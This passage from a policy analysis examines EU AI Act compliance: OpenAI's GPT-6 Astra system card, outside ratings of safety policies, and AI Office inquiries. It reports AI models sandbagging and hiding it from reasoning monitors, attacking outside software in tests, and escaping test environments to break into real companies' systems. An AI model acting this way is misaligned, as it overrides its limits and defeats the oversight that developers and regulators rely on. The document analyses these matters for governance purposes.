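| Safety measures and their limitations | Monitoring of all use of tools, with tests in which the monitors failed | Yes |
| Security measures | Encryption, isolation and tighter access controls | At least in part |
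| Plans for the next six months | Research into new ways to monitor models | At least in part |
| Reports from outside evaluators | Findings and limitations from several outside testers | Yes, in summary form |
| Changes to the wider risk landscape | A decline in how well humans can monitor the model's reasoning | Yes |

The card is most useful on the last of these subjects. The Code asks developers to tell the AI Office if a model's written reasoning becomes harder for humans to follow, because monitors often rely on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI also tells the public. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute also found that Astra could solve much harder maths problems than the older model without writing down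 any reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve problems of about 31 minutes, up from under four minutes for the older model.

OpenAI published other unfavourable results. In simulated hacking exercises by the AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects to reach its goal. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out internet access. The card is therefore more than marketing, and the Model Report may well rely on many of the same tests.

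One of OpenAI's reasons for releasing Astra despite the decline in monitoring is that it is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. That would not be enough in a Model Report, because the Code requires developers to assess whether the risks are acceptable under their own criteria, and a better-behaved model can still be riskier if it is much more capable. Astra reached the Critical cyber level, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. In the confidential report, OpenAI should explain how the new safeguards offset this increase in capability, with a margin in case they fail.

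According to the card, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for three days. For only two of those days, it had extensive access to a version whose reasoning it could read. This is far short of the 20 business days the Code gives as an example, though other testers may have had longer. Apollo thought its results were weak evidence about Astra's behaviour, partly because of the short time and partly because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. OpenAI has to describe in the Model Report the access and resources it gave its evaluators, so the AI Office should be able to check whether the others had more time.

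Some of the required material would be harmful to publish. The 60 biology questions are useful partly because no model could have seen them in training, so a responsible system card should not include any of them. But a complete Model Report on Astra should include some of them with Astra's answers, because the Code requires random samples from each relevant test.

### How much the gaps can establish

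The confidential Framework may contain everything missing from the summary, including detailed timelines, numerical margins and a list of safeguards for each tier. The gaps are therefore very weak evidence that OpenAI has fallen short of the Code.

OpenAI's own statements are better evidence. It would have had little reason to call its approach to manipulation exploratory if its confidential Framework had a well-developed tier for that risk. Its announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level also shows that the published cyber scale needs another tier. The AI Office could quickly check both points in the Framework, which it should already have.

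Even a complete Framework would not show whether OpenAI follows it. OpenAI says it will write a plan to fix any lapses that its yearly review finds, but it does not promise to make those lapses public.

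## How outsiders judge documents they cannot read

When a company has not labelled any document as a public summary, outsiders have to rely on safety policies, system cards and other people's reports. Several organisations turn this material into tables, scores or grades.

These ratings tend to merge three questions: whether a company sent its documents to the AI Office, whether the documents are good enough, and whether the company does what they describe. The answers can easily differ. For example, a company could file a weak Framework on time and follow it exactly.

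| Method | Did the company file? | Is the document adequate? | Does the company follow it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching public policies to the Code | Almost no evidence | Some evidence, if the filing resembles the public policy | No evidence |
| Scoring or grading public policies | Almost no evidence | Some evidence, on the same condition | Very little |
| Scoring how much a company discloses | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Very little |
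| Outside tests, incidents and whistleblowers | Only if a whistleblower reveals it | Some evidence, for example if a test finds a danger the company missed | The best evidence outsiders have |

### Matching public policies to the Code

The simplest method is to take each measure in the Code and look for matching text in what companies have published. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, did this for the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft. They searched safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents from over a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

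This is useful evidence against the claim that the Code asks for things no company could do. It is much weaker evidence about any one company, because the five companies may not be the same five for each measure, and a relevant passage may still be vague. The study was not meant to indicate legal compliance. It is dated 11 July 2025, the day after the Commission published the final Code, which has 10 safety and security commitments, down from 16 in the draft.

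A November 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compares the final Code's measures on governance and reporting with the public policies of eight companies. Three of the companies had no safety framework to compare. A companion table covers safeguards and cybersecurity (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

Neither table gives scores, but they show some clear gaps. xAI's policy mentions no internal or external audit and identifies no oversight body, although the Code calls for both assurance and oversight. Google DeepMind's policy mentions auditing only as an example of a safeguard. The companies' confidential Frameworks may be more complete.

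The updated comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) makes it more likely that Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for both the EU and California. The March 2026 version of the framework has two tiers for harmful manipulation, a risk missing from the December 2025 announcement, although Anthropic's approach to it is still exploratory. The framework also defines "systemic risk", the EU's term, partly by the thresholds in California's law of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

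A comparison like this depends heavily on choosing the right document. The institute's 2026 comparison of risk thresholds used OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rather than the public summary of OpenAI's EU Framework, which had come out six days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. In the 2025 table, several entries for Google DeepMind come from version 2.0 of its framework, although the heading lists version 3.0. Readers could therefore think a company has a gap that it has already filled, or credit it with a promise it has dropped.

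### Scoring and grading the policies

A table of quotations leaves readers to judge how good each policy is. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the public frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where safety practices have had decades to develop.

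The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. Each criterion gets a score from 0%, if the policy doesn't mention it, to 100%. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave the four areas equal weight. One researcher scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores. The team worked on the scores until few disagreements remained, but there is no agreement rate in its account of the process.

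Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best provisions from all 12 policies would still have scored only a little over half. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, which the Code requires signatories to do. Most scored zero for having an executive dedicated to managing risk, which the Code suggests but does not strictly require.

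The seven signatories in the sample averaged 21%, and the five other companies averaged 16%. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the signatories' average would also be 16%, so whether a company signed is a weak indicator of the quality of its public policy.

A percentage like this does not measure compliance with the Code. The criteria resemble parts of the Code, but they set a deliberately ambitious standard, and the researchers left matching them to the Code for future work. They also scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy rather than its Frontier Compliance Framework, which they considered less comprehensive. That was reasonable for a study of company policies, but the compliance framework is probably closer to what the AI Office received.

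Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a policy described a process, not whether the process was any good. A company could score well for defining a clear danger threshold, even one set too high to catch a dangerous model. The score also doesn't measure whether a company keeps its promises. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them.

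The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, including the signatories Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral AI, and has 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded the areas they knew best, using public evidence and companies' answers to a survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get an overall grade.

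Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI and Mistral AI failed. Meta, unlike xAI and Mistral AI, has signed no part of the Code, but it got a C- for its safety framework, ahead of xAI's D and Mistral AI's F. Mistral AI had published no framework, and it would probably have received much the same grade even if it had sent the AI Office an excellent one.

The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts agreed, which makes small differences between companies hard to interpret. OpenAI's overall score was 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The index lists this score as a C in its table but a C+ in its text.

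The two ratings of safety policies are also not independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, although its own reviewers chose the grades. If the same weakness in a policy appears in both ratings, both may be based on the same reading of the same passage.

The most serious problem is connecting what the documents say with what companies do. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (winter 2025) concluded that companies' safety practices fell short of the Code and other emerging standards. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) reported this to a much wider audience. But the Index's reviewers had not seen the confidential Frameworks or Model Reports, so they could not know whether these met the Code's standard.

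Ratings are more reliable when they compare two versions of a public policy, because anyone can check the comparison against the published texts. For example, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the summer finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

Nobody appears to run a public tracker of compliance with the Code. The institute's index has an indicator for the Code, but it only records whether a company has signed. SaferAI updated its ranking of safety policies in July 2026, while two other trackers of company safety practices, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, were last updated in September 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 policies and refers to the Code's guidance but does not score the policies. A compliance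 tracker would need an official list of covered models and filing dates, which the Commission does not publish.

### Scoring how much companies disclose

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much a company tells the public, not how good its safety work is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 one-point items. Thirty-four items cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a company's main model, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. This edition, from December 2025, appears to be the latest.

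Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. For the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and Mistral AI, the researchers searched public sources with help from an AI agent. The results suggest that even a careful search misses a good deal of what companies publish. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for 13 items per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed for eight.

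Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* shows how strict the scoring is. One question is about the main sources of user data in the model's training. Mistral AI got no point for it because its terms explain when the company trains on customers' data, which does not directly answer the question. The company also scored zero on where its training data came from, which it says it does not disclose.

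Those zeros are a fair measure of what the public knows. But a company has to describe its training data to the AI Office in its Model Report, so it could get no points for data in Stanford's index and still have filed a complete report.

Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, up from about 85% in the two earlier editions. That is good, but less impressive than it looks, because two people who each awarded points at random to 40% of the items would agree about 52% of the time. The agreement rate also shows only that the researchers read the evidence the same way, not that the evidence was complete or true.

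The average score in the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Much of the fall may be due to a harder test, because the researchers kept only nine items unchanged. Changes to the test affect rankings less. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025.

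Signatories scored 11.2 points more than other companies, which implies averages of about 45 and 34. With only 13 companies, a single company can change the gap a lot. The gap would be about 4 points without IBM, which scored 95, and about 19 without AI21 Labs, a non-signatory that scored 66. The Code can't explain much of the gap, because companies chose which models to enter in May 2025, before the final Code came out. Wan and colleagues think the Code had not yet affected the scores. The paper discloses that Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, helped write the Code.

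The overall score is a poor guide to what a Model Report might contain, because many items are unrelated to systemic risk. OpenAI got only 35 points overall but earned 60% of the available risk points, the same share as Anthropic and three times Google's. xAI and Mistral AI earned no risk points. IBM earned all of them, but its entry, Granite 3.3, is a small model by current standards and may not need a Model Report.

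The table puts the signatories' ratings side by side. None of the columns shows whether a company filed anything.

| Signatory | Public policy, Stelling and colleagues | Public policy, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Disclosure out of 100, Wan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | 46 (43 in one passage) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | 35 |
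| Google | 20% | C | C | 41 |
| Amazon | 18% | Not rated | Not rated | 39 |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not rated | Not rated | Declined to take part |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | 14 |
| Cohere | 8% | Not rated | Not rated | Declined to take part |
| Mistral AI | No public policy | F | F | High teens |
| IBM | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | 95 |
| WRITER | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | 72 |

### How companies and raters answer each other

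Stanford's researchers sent each company its initial scores and invited a response. On average, companies clarified or corrected 18.9 of the 100 items, and scores rose by almost 10 points. A company that doesn't respond may therefore look less open than it is.

Some companies objected to taking part. One told the researchers that it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and a third said that its team was too busy. The paper does not name these companies.

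The Future of Life Institute also lets companies add to the public evidence through a 35-question survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented five companies' participation in the winter survey as a win for transparency. Five of the nine companies also answered the summer survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Mistral AI and xAI were among the four that did not. Detailed public replies to the institute's grades or SaferAI's scores are harder to find.

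A signatory could reasonably object that it has given the regulator a much fuller account than the raters can see, and the raters largely concede this. The Future of Life Institute writes that because companies control what they disclose, it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

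SaferAI's researchers defend their method more firmly. They chose practices they believe companies should document publicly, so they think a low score probably means that the policy, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. They argue that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company that publishes little from a careless one that promises a lot.

This is a good defence of the ratings as a guide to whether the public has reason to trust a company. It works less well for judging compliance with the Code, which lets companies keep most of the detail confidential. California law may even encourage them to do so, because the state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a vague public policy and put the specifics in the EU filing. A low score for vagueness would then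 partly reflect legal caution. There is no public evidence of how often this happens.

### Tests, incidents and whistleblowers

Outsiders can learn more about whether a company follows its Framework from evidence that the company did not produce. Independent evaluators are the most systematic source. If an outside tester finds that a model can do something dangerous that its developer had ruled out, the developer's risk assessment was probably poor. If the tester easily gets around a safeguard, the developer may have overstated how well it works.

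Outside evaluators usually depend on the company for access, and often for payment. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay some of these evaluators. The Code rules out evaluators who depend financially on the developer, but a normal fee does not necessarily make a large organisation dependent. Readers would need to know how much of the evaluator's income came from the company and whether the evaluator could publish without the company's permission. The institute found that companies disclose too little about such arrangements.

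OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing only after "some period of broad internal use". The outsiders' report could be excellent evidence about the released model but little evidence of whether OpenAI had assessed the risks of using it internally. A short test that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, as Apollo Research said of its three days with GPT-6 Astra.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators work inside the companies, where they could check whether safety and governance processes are adequate and match the published framework. They could also review internal security documents, try to break into live systems and observe the staff who run training. In principle, they could judge both the quality of a confidential Framework and whether the company followed it. The public would still depend on what the evaluators were allowed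 to publish.

Incidents are harder to interpret than test results. A serious incident can show that a safeguard failed, but not necessarily that the company broke its Framework, because no Framework commits a company to eliminating all risk. The company may have followed every step and been unlucky, or the Framework may have been too weak. Incident counts also make some companies look worse because their models are popular, which creates more chances for harm, or because they monitor their models closely and so find more problems to report.

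The institute's summer index tries to allow for this by covering how companies responded as well as what went wrong. Including the responses makes it more useful for judging whether a company follows its Framework, since a signatory should reconsider its case for a model's safety after a serious incident. But an outsider who sees no public change still can't tell whether the company sent the AI Office an updated Model Report.

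Whistleblowers could answer all three questions directly. An employee may know that a company missed a deadline, left a worrying test result out of its report or released a model without a required safeguard. Under the Code, signatories should regularly remind staff of the whistleblowing policy and protect those who raise concerns from retaliation.

Of the nine companies in the summer index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published such a policy. Reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. If employees fear for their jobs, their silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

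The absence of whistleblower complaints is weak evidence that a developer complies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of developers comply, and that a whistleblower makes a credible complaint at 1% of those that comply and 20% of those that don't. A complaint would lower the chance that a particular developer complies from 80% to about 17%, but the absence of one would raise it only to about 83%.

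### How much a missing summary proves

The same reasoning applies to public summaries. These numbers are also invented, because nobody outside the AI Office knows the real ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 developers comply, meaning here that they sent the AI Office the documents they owed. Suppose also that a public summary is missing for half of the developers that comply, since the Code often lets them leave it out, and for 90% of those that don't.

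| | Summary published | Summary missing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers that comply | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Developers that do not comply | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

If you know only that a developer has no published summary, it is one of the 58 in the middle column. Of these, 40 comply, so the chance that it complies has fallen from 80% to about 69%, which means it still probably complies. If it had published a summary, the chance would have risen to 40 out of 42, or about 95%.

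A missing summary is stronger evidence of noncompliance when developers that don't comply omit summaries much more often than those that do. Here the rates are 90% and 50%, which are too close to prove much. If only 10% of compliant developers' summaries were missing, a missing summary would lower the chance of compliance from 80% to about 31%. Outsiders can therefore infer less from a missing summary when the duty to publish is vaguer.

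The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who initially thought that only half of developers complied would put the chance that this company did at about 36% after finding no summary. Two people can therefore see the same missing summary and reasonably disagree about whether the company has probably complied.

Repeating the calculation for every missing document would overstate the evidence against a company, because the absences may share a cause. If a company has published no summary for its Framework or for any of three models, a single decision by its lawyers not to publish could explain all four absences. The searcher may also have missed a summary with an unfamiliar title, which would weaken the evidence further.

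An official list of filings would be much more informative. Suppose that mistakes kept 1% of compliant developers off the list, and that no developer appeared on it without filing. If a developer were missing from the list, the chance that it had complied would then fall from 80% to about 4%. Outsiders could use the list to check whether the AI Office had received the documents, without the list revealing their contents, but they could not use it to judge whether the documents were any good.

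## How the AI Office has checked the filings

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand answers from developers instead of just asking for them. It has sent more than one round of formal questions but does not appear to have published a finding on any Framework or Model Report. Outsiders have to infer what it has checked from speeches, short Commission notices, and accounts by journalists and one lawyer.

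### The Commission's powers

The Act gives the Commission three powers over developers, which Lawfare presents as a sequence of increasing severity, with fines to back them up.

The sequence starts with requests for information under Article 91. The Commission can demand technical documentation, Model Reports and other evidence of compliance from any provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it signed the Code. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, what information it wants and the deadline. A request takes the AI Office little effort, but a developer that never tested a model for some danger can truthfully reply that it has no results.

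Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself, either through the kind of interface customers use or with deeper access, which can include source code. It can do this if a company's answers to its requests are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The Scientific Panel can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert. Under rules adopted by the European Commission (2025), at least a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert. By testing the model, the AI Office could rerun the tests in a Model Report instead of relying on the developer's account of them.

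Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, so a worrying passage in a Model Report is not enough on its own. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 93 does not set this condition for these harsher steps, although any measure must be necessary and appropriate. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

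Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company simply for refusing a request, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a company for giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

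If a developer deliberately or negligently leaves a bad test result out of its reply to a formal request that asked for it, the Commission can fine it for the incomplete reply alone. Leaving the same result out of a Model Report under the Code is not enough for a fine unless the Commission also shows a breach of the Act.

The Commission appears to have publicly confirmed using only Article 91 so far.

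### The people available to read the filings

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. That is probably enough to read the filings, but not to repeat much of the testing behind them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten developers each sent one Framework and four Model Reports a year, giving the unit 50 documents to read, or about one a week. If one person spent 20 working days testing each of the 40 models for each of the four main risks, the testing would take 3,200 working days, or about 15 people working full time for a year. Real tests often need a team.

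The Scientific Panel gives the AI Office more expertise than labour. Its 60 members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most work in academia, according to the European Commission. They include Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code's safety chapter, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra. These members know what a good Model Report should contain. But panel members do not routinely receive the filings, and at their second regular meeting, on 23 November, they were still deciding what their first work should cover.

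The AI Office has also appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford whose work includes model testing and evaluation. He is one of the 60 experts listed as panel members. The Commission can also hire outside contractors, but how many of them help with the filings, if any, does not appear to be public.

Some checks may start with a tip. When the powers took effect, the European Commission announced a secure tool for people who work with AI developers to report possible violations, and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. A tip from inside a company could show the AI Office which part of a long filing to question.

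### The first requests

Public accounts of the first requests disagree about when the Commission sent them and who received them.

Mätzler dates the letters to 24 August. His firm represents model providers, so he may well have seen one. Two days later, a Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

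Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, then confirmed the requests in an interview with Euractiv. Nemko Digital's summary of the interview, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (9 September 2026), dates the requests to "this week". That can't be right for the first batch, since the spokesman had already described it in August. The phrase probably comes from Euractiv's article.

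The number of recipients is less clear because accounts of the requests differ. According to Nemko Digital's summary, Virkkunen said that the safety requests went only to selected developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of the others. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Mätzler instead describes requests to general-purpose providers, with additional questions about Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models. The spokesman gave a single figure for all the requests.

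These accounts are mostly consistent if more than 30 companies received questions about the ordinary duties and a smaller group also received questions about safety, whether in the same letter or a separate one.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral AI, and none had replied before publication. Receiving a request is not a sign of wrongdoing. The Commission sent none to some companies it already knew well, so being left out does not indicate neglect.

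*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports two speeches in which Virkkunen gave more detail. On 9 October, she told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, she listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

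Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Some later coverage, such as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says Virkkunen said that the two companies had received requests. But according to Constantin, Virkkunen named neither company in Dublin, so at that point the names came from Euronews, not from an official on the record.

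According to Nemko Digital's summary, which is the most specific about the questions, the AI Office asked how developers protect their models and the buildings and equipment that house them, including against theft by other AI systems. It also asked what access outside evaluators get, what developers do with the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how developers monitor a model after release.

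Much of what the AI Office asked for should already be in a Model Report. It may have asked anyway because it found those parts of the reports too thin, because it wanted answers that carry a fine if they are misleading, or because some recipients did not have to submit a Model Report yet. The question about evaluators' recommendations covers something the filings may not show, since a developer could include a critical report in full and then ignore it.

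Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the Commission cannot fine a company merely for ignoring a simple request. The AI Act has no such exemption. Article 101 allows fines for any failure to comply with a request under Article 91, so a company that ignored a letter because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

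During an internal test of their hacking abilities in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the breach. On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member expert body established by the UN General Assembly, announced its assessment of the Hugging Face breach. The panel's default interpretation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

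If the problem was poor isolation of the test environment, OpenAI could describe a better-isolated one in the security section of a Model Report. If an agent can hide what it is doing, the test results are also in doubt, because it may hide its behaviour from the testers too.

A Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before disclosing them publicly, and that they would send more information, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. The official also said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

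In the autumn, the AI Office formally followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, confirms that the Office sent both companies requests and that the panel had contributed questions since its meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security as a result.

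A day earlier, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cited the news site Rapporteur as saying that the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. OpenAI had already published evidence of this for GPT-6 Astra, and such evidence also belongs in a Model Report. The AI Office may have been checking whether OpenAI was as frank in its confidential account as in its public one, but nothing the Office has published confirms that.

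The table shows the most likely sequence.

| Questions about | Sent | Recipients | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright and training content | 24 August 2026 | More than 30 companies | Number from a Commission spokesman, date from Mätzler |
| Security, outside evaluation and monitoring | Probably also 24 August | Selected developers of the most advanced models | Topics from Virkkunen, date inferred |
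| Breaches of containment and the companies' response | In the autumn, at least partly after 9 October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Confirmed by the European Commission |
| Models becoming harder to monitor | By 24 November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Rapporteur, as summarised by Uuk |

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model guessed its way into the systems of three real companies, which it had misidentified as part of the exercise. The Commission's November notice does not mention Google. The AI Office may be questioning Google separately, or may be satisfied with what Google has already provided.

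### The documents judged insufficient

The closest thing to a public assessment of any company's filings is in the Euronews report of 14 October. According to Constantin's and Bot Mutiny's accounts of that report, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the Office judged insufficient before it sent its requests.

Neither account identifies the documents. They seem more likely to be incident papers than Model Reports, because the story was about the two incidents and the Commission official had said in July that the companies would send more information about them. They could still be Model Reports, since companies send those under a voluntary code. In that case, "insufficient" might mean only that they lacked information the Office wanted after the incidents. A Model Report finished in June could meet every requirement of the Code and still contain nothing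 about a breach in July.

The Euronews story is therefore not good evidence that the AI Office has rejected a Model Report. It does suggest that the Office read what the companies sent, compared it with what it needed to know, and was willing to say that it was not enough. No one could say with confidence that the Office did all of this in the first year.

### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

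Both incidents happened during tests, and the lawyers in Constantin's account argue that the research exemption in Article 2(8) of the Act covers testing. If the exemption applies, OpenAI and Anthropic had no duty under the Act to prevent or report the incidents, however serious.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. This exception is a weak basis for bringing the incidents under the Act, even if an agent broke into a real company, because neither developer intended its test to leave the simulated environment.

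There are better arguments against the exemption. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Including development would make little sense if nothing before release mattered. A defender of the exemption can reply that the duty begins at release but then also covers how the company developed the model, which is also a reasonable reading.

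The Commission's rule that versions from the same large training run are one model may help it more. If an agent in a test ran on a new version of a model already on sale in Europe, the developer would struggle to argue that the model had not reached the market. The rule would not help the Commission with an entirely new model, so one agent's model could count as having reached the market while another's in the same test did not.

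*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) takes a middle position, arguing that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. (A Maarten Herbosch, evidently the same person, is a member of the Scientific Panel.) The paper's view seems the most plausible. The Act probably covers some testing incidents, but whether it covers a particular one may depend on details, such as which version of a model was running, that have little to do with how dangerous the incident was.

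The dispute matters less for the filings than for the incidents themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, and a security failure in one test may reveal a weakness in how the company protects all its models. The AI Office can reasonably ask about such a weakness even if the model that escaped was outside the Act. If the developer later releases that model in the EU, its Model Report has to justify the release, which would be hard to do convincingly without discussing the escape.

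A company could still refuse to answer questions about an unreleased model and leave the courts to decide whether it must answer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly that it would refuse.

### What the AI Office has published

The AI Office does not appear to have announced that any Framework or Model Report was good, or that any was late, incomplete or unconvincing. It has also not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine. Four months is a short time for a formal case, so the absence of penalties is weak evidence of the filings' quality.

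The Office has told its advisers more than it has told the public. On 16 November it updated the Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, on its enforcement work, and a week later it described its first enforcement actions to the Scientific Panel. The published summaries of both meetings leave out the results. Confidentiality rules would stop the Office from releasing much of a filing, but would not obviously stop it from publishing general lessons, such as the most common weakness in the Frameworks it has read.

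The AI Office may also be silent because it prefers to settle problems privately. A Commission official said in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* on 30 July that the Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers. If the Office persuades a company to rewrite a poor risk assessment, the public may never learn that the first version was poor.

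The most detailed document so far is the report on risk responsibility that the European Commission published on 28 October. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. It covers who is responsible for what, whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and whether the company has a healthy risk culture.

The report is guidance, not a finding about any company. Its focus on how companies allocate responsibility could mean that the first Frameworks were vague on this point, but the Code's loose wording could also explain it.

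Outsiders can still compare the report's checklist with what companies publish and use it to ask more precise questions, for example about the role of OpenAI's Irish board. Only the AI Office can see whether the confidential Framework contains the answers.

### Making risk assessments comparable

Critics of the current system mostly accept that the AI Office can get the documents. They doubt that it can learn enough from them.

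GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published on 19 October, identifies three problems with how developers assess biological risks. Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare their results. They mostly test the standard version of a model, and pay less consistent attention to versions for "trusted access" programmes, which give vetted users such as biologists abilities that the standard version doesn't offer. And the Office can see little of what happens inside a company when staff find a new biological risk.

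The first problem is that developers may report results that can't be compared. One developer might report that novices using its model completed twice as many steps of a laboratory task as novices using a search engine, while another might report that its model scored 70% on a test where experts scored 80%. Even if both results were accurate and relevant, the AI Office could not tell from them which model was more dangerous, or whether one company had set its threshold for extra safeguards much higher than the other.

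GovAI, a research organisation, makes nine recommendations. Its priorities include reporting in a standard format how much a model helps people with dangerous biological work, evaluating trusted access programmes, testing how well safeguards withstand misuse, and stating what response each capability threshold triggers. It also wants processes for monitoring, escalating and reporting biological risks after release. Some of this would require the AI Office to issue new guidance or revise the Code.

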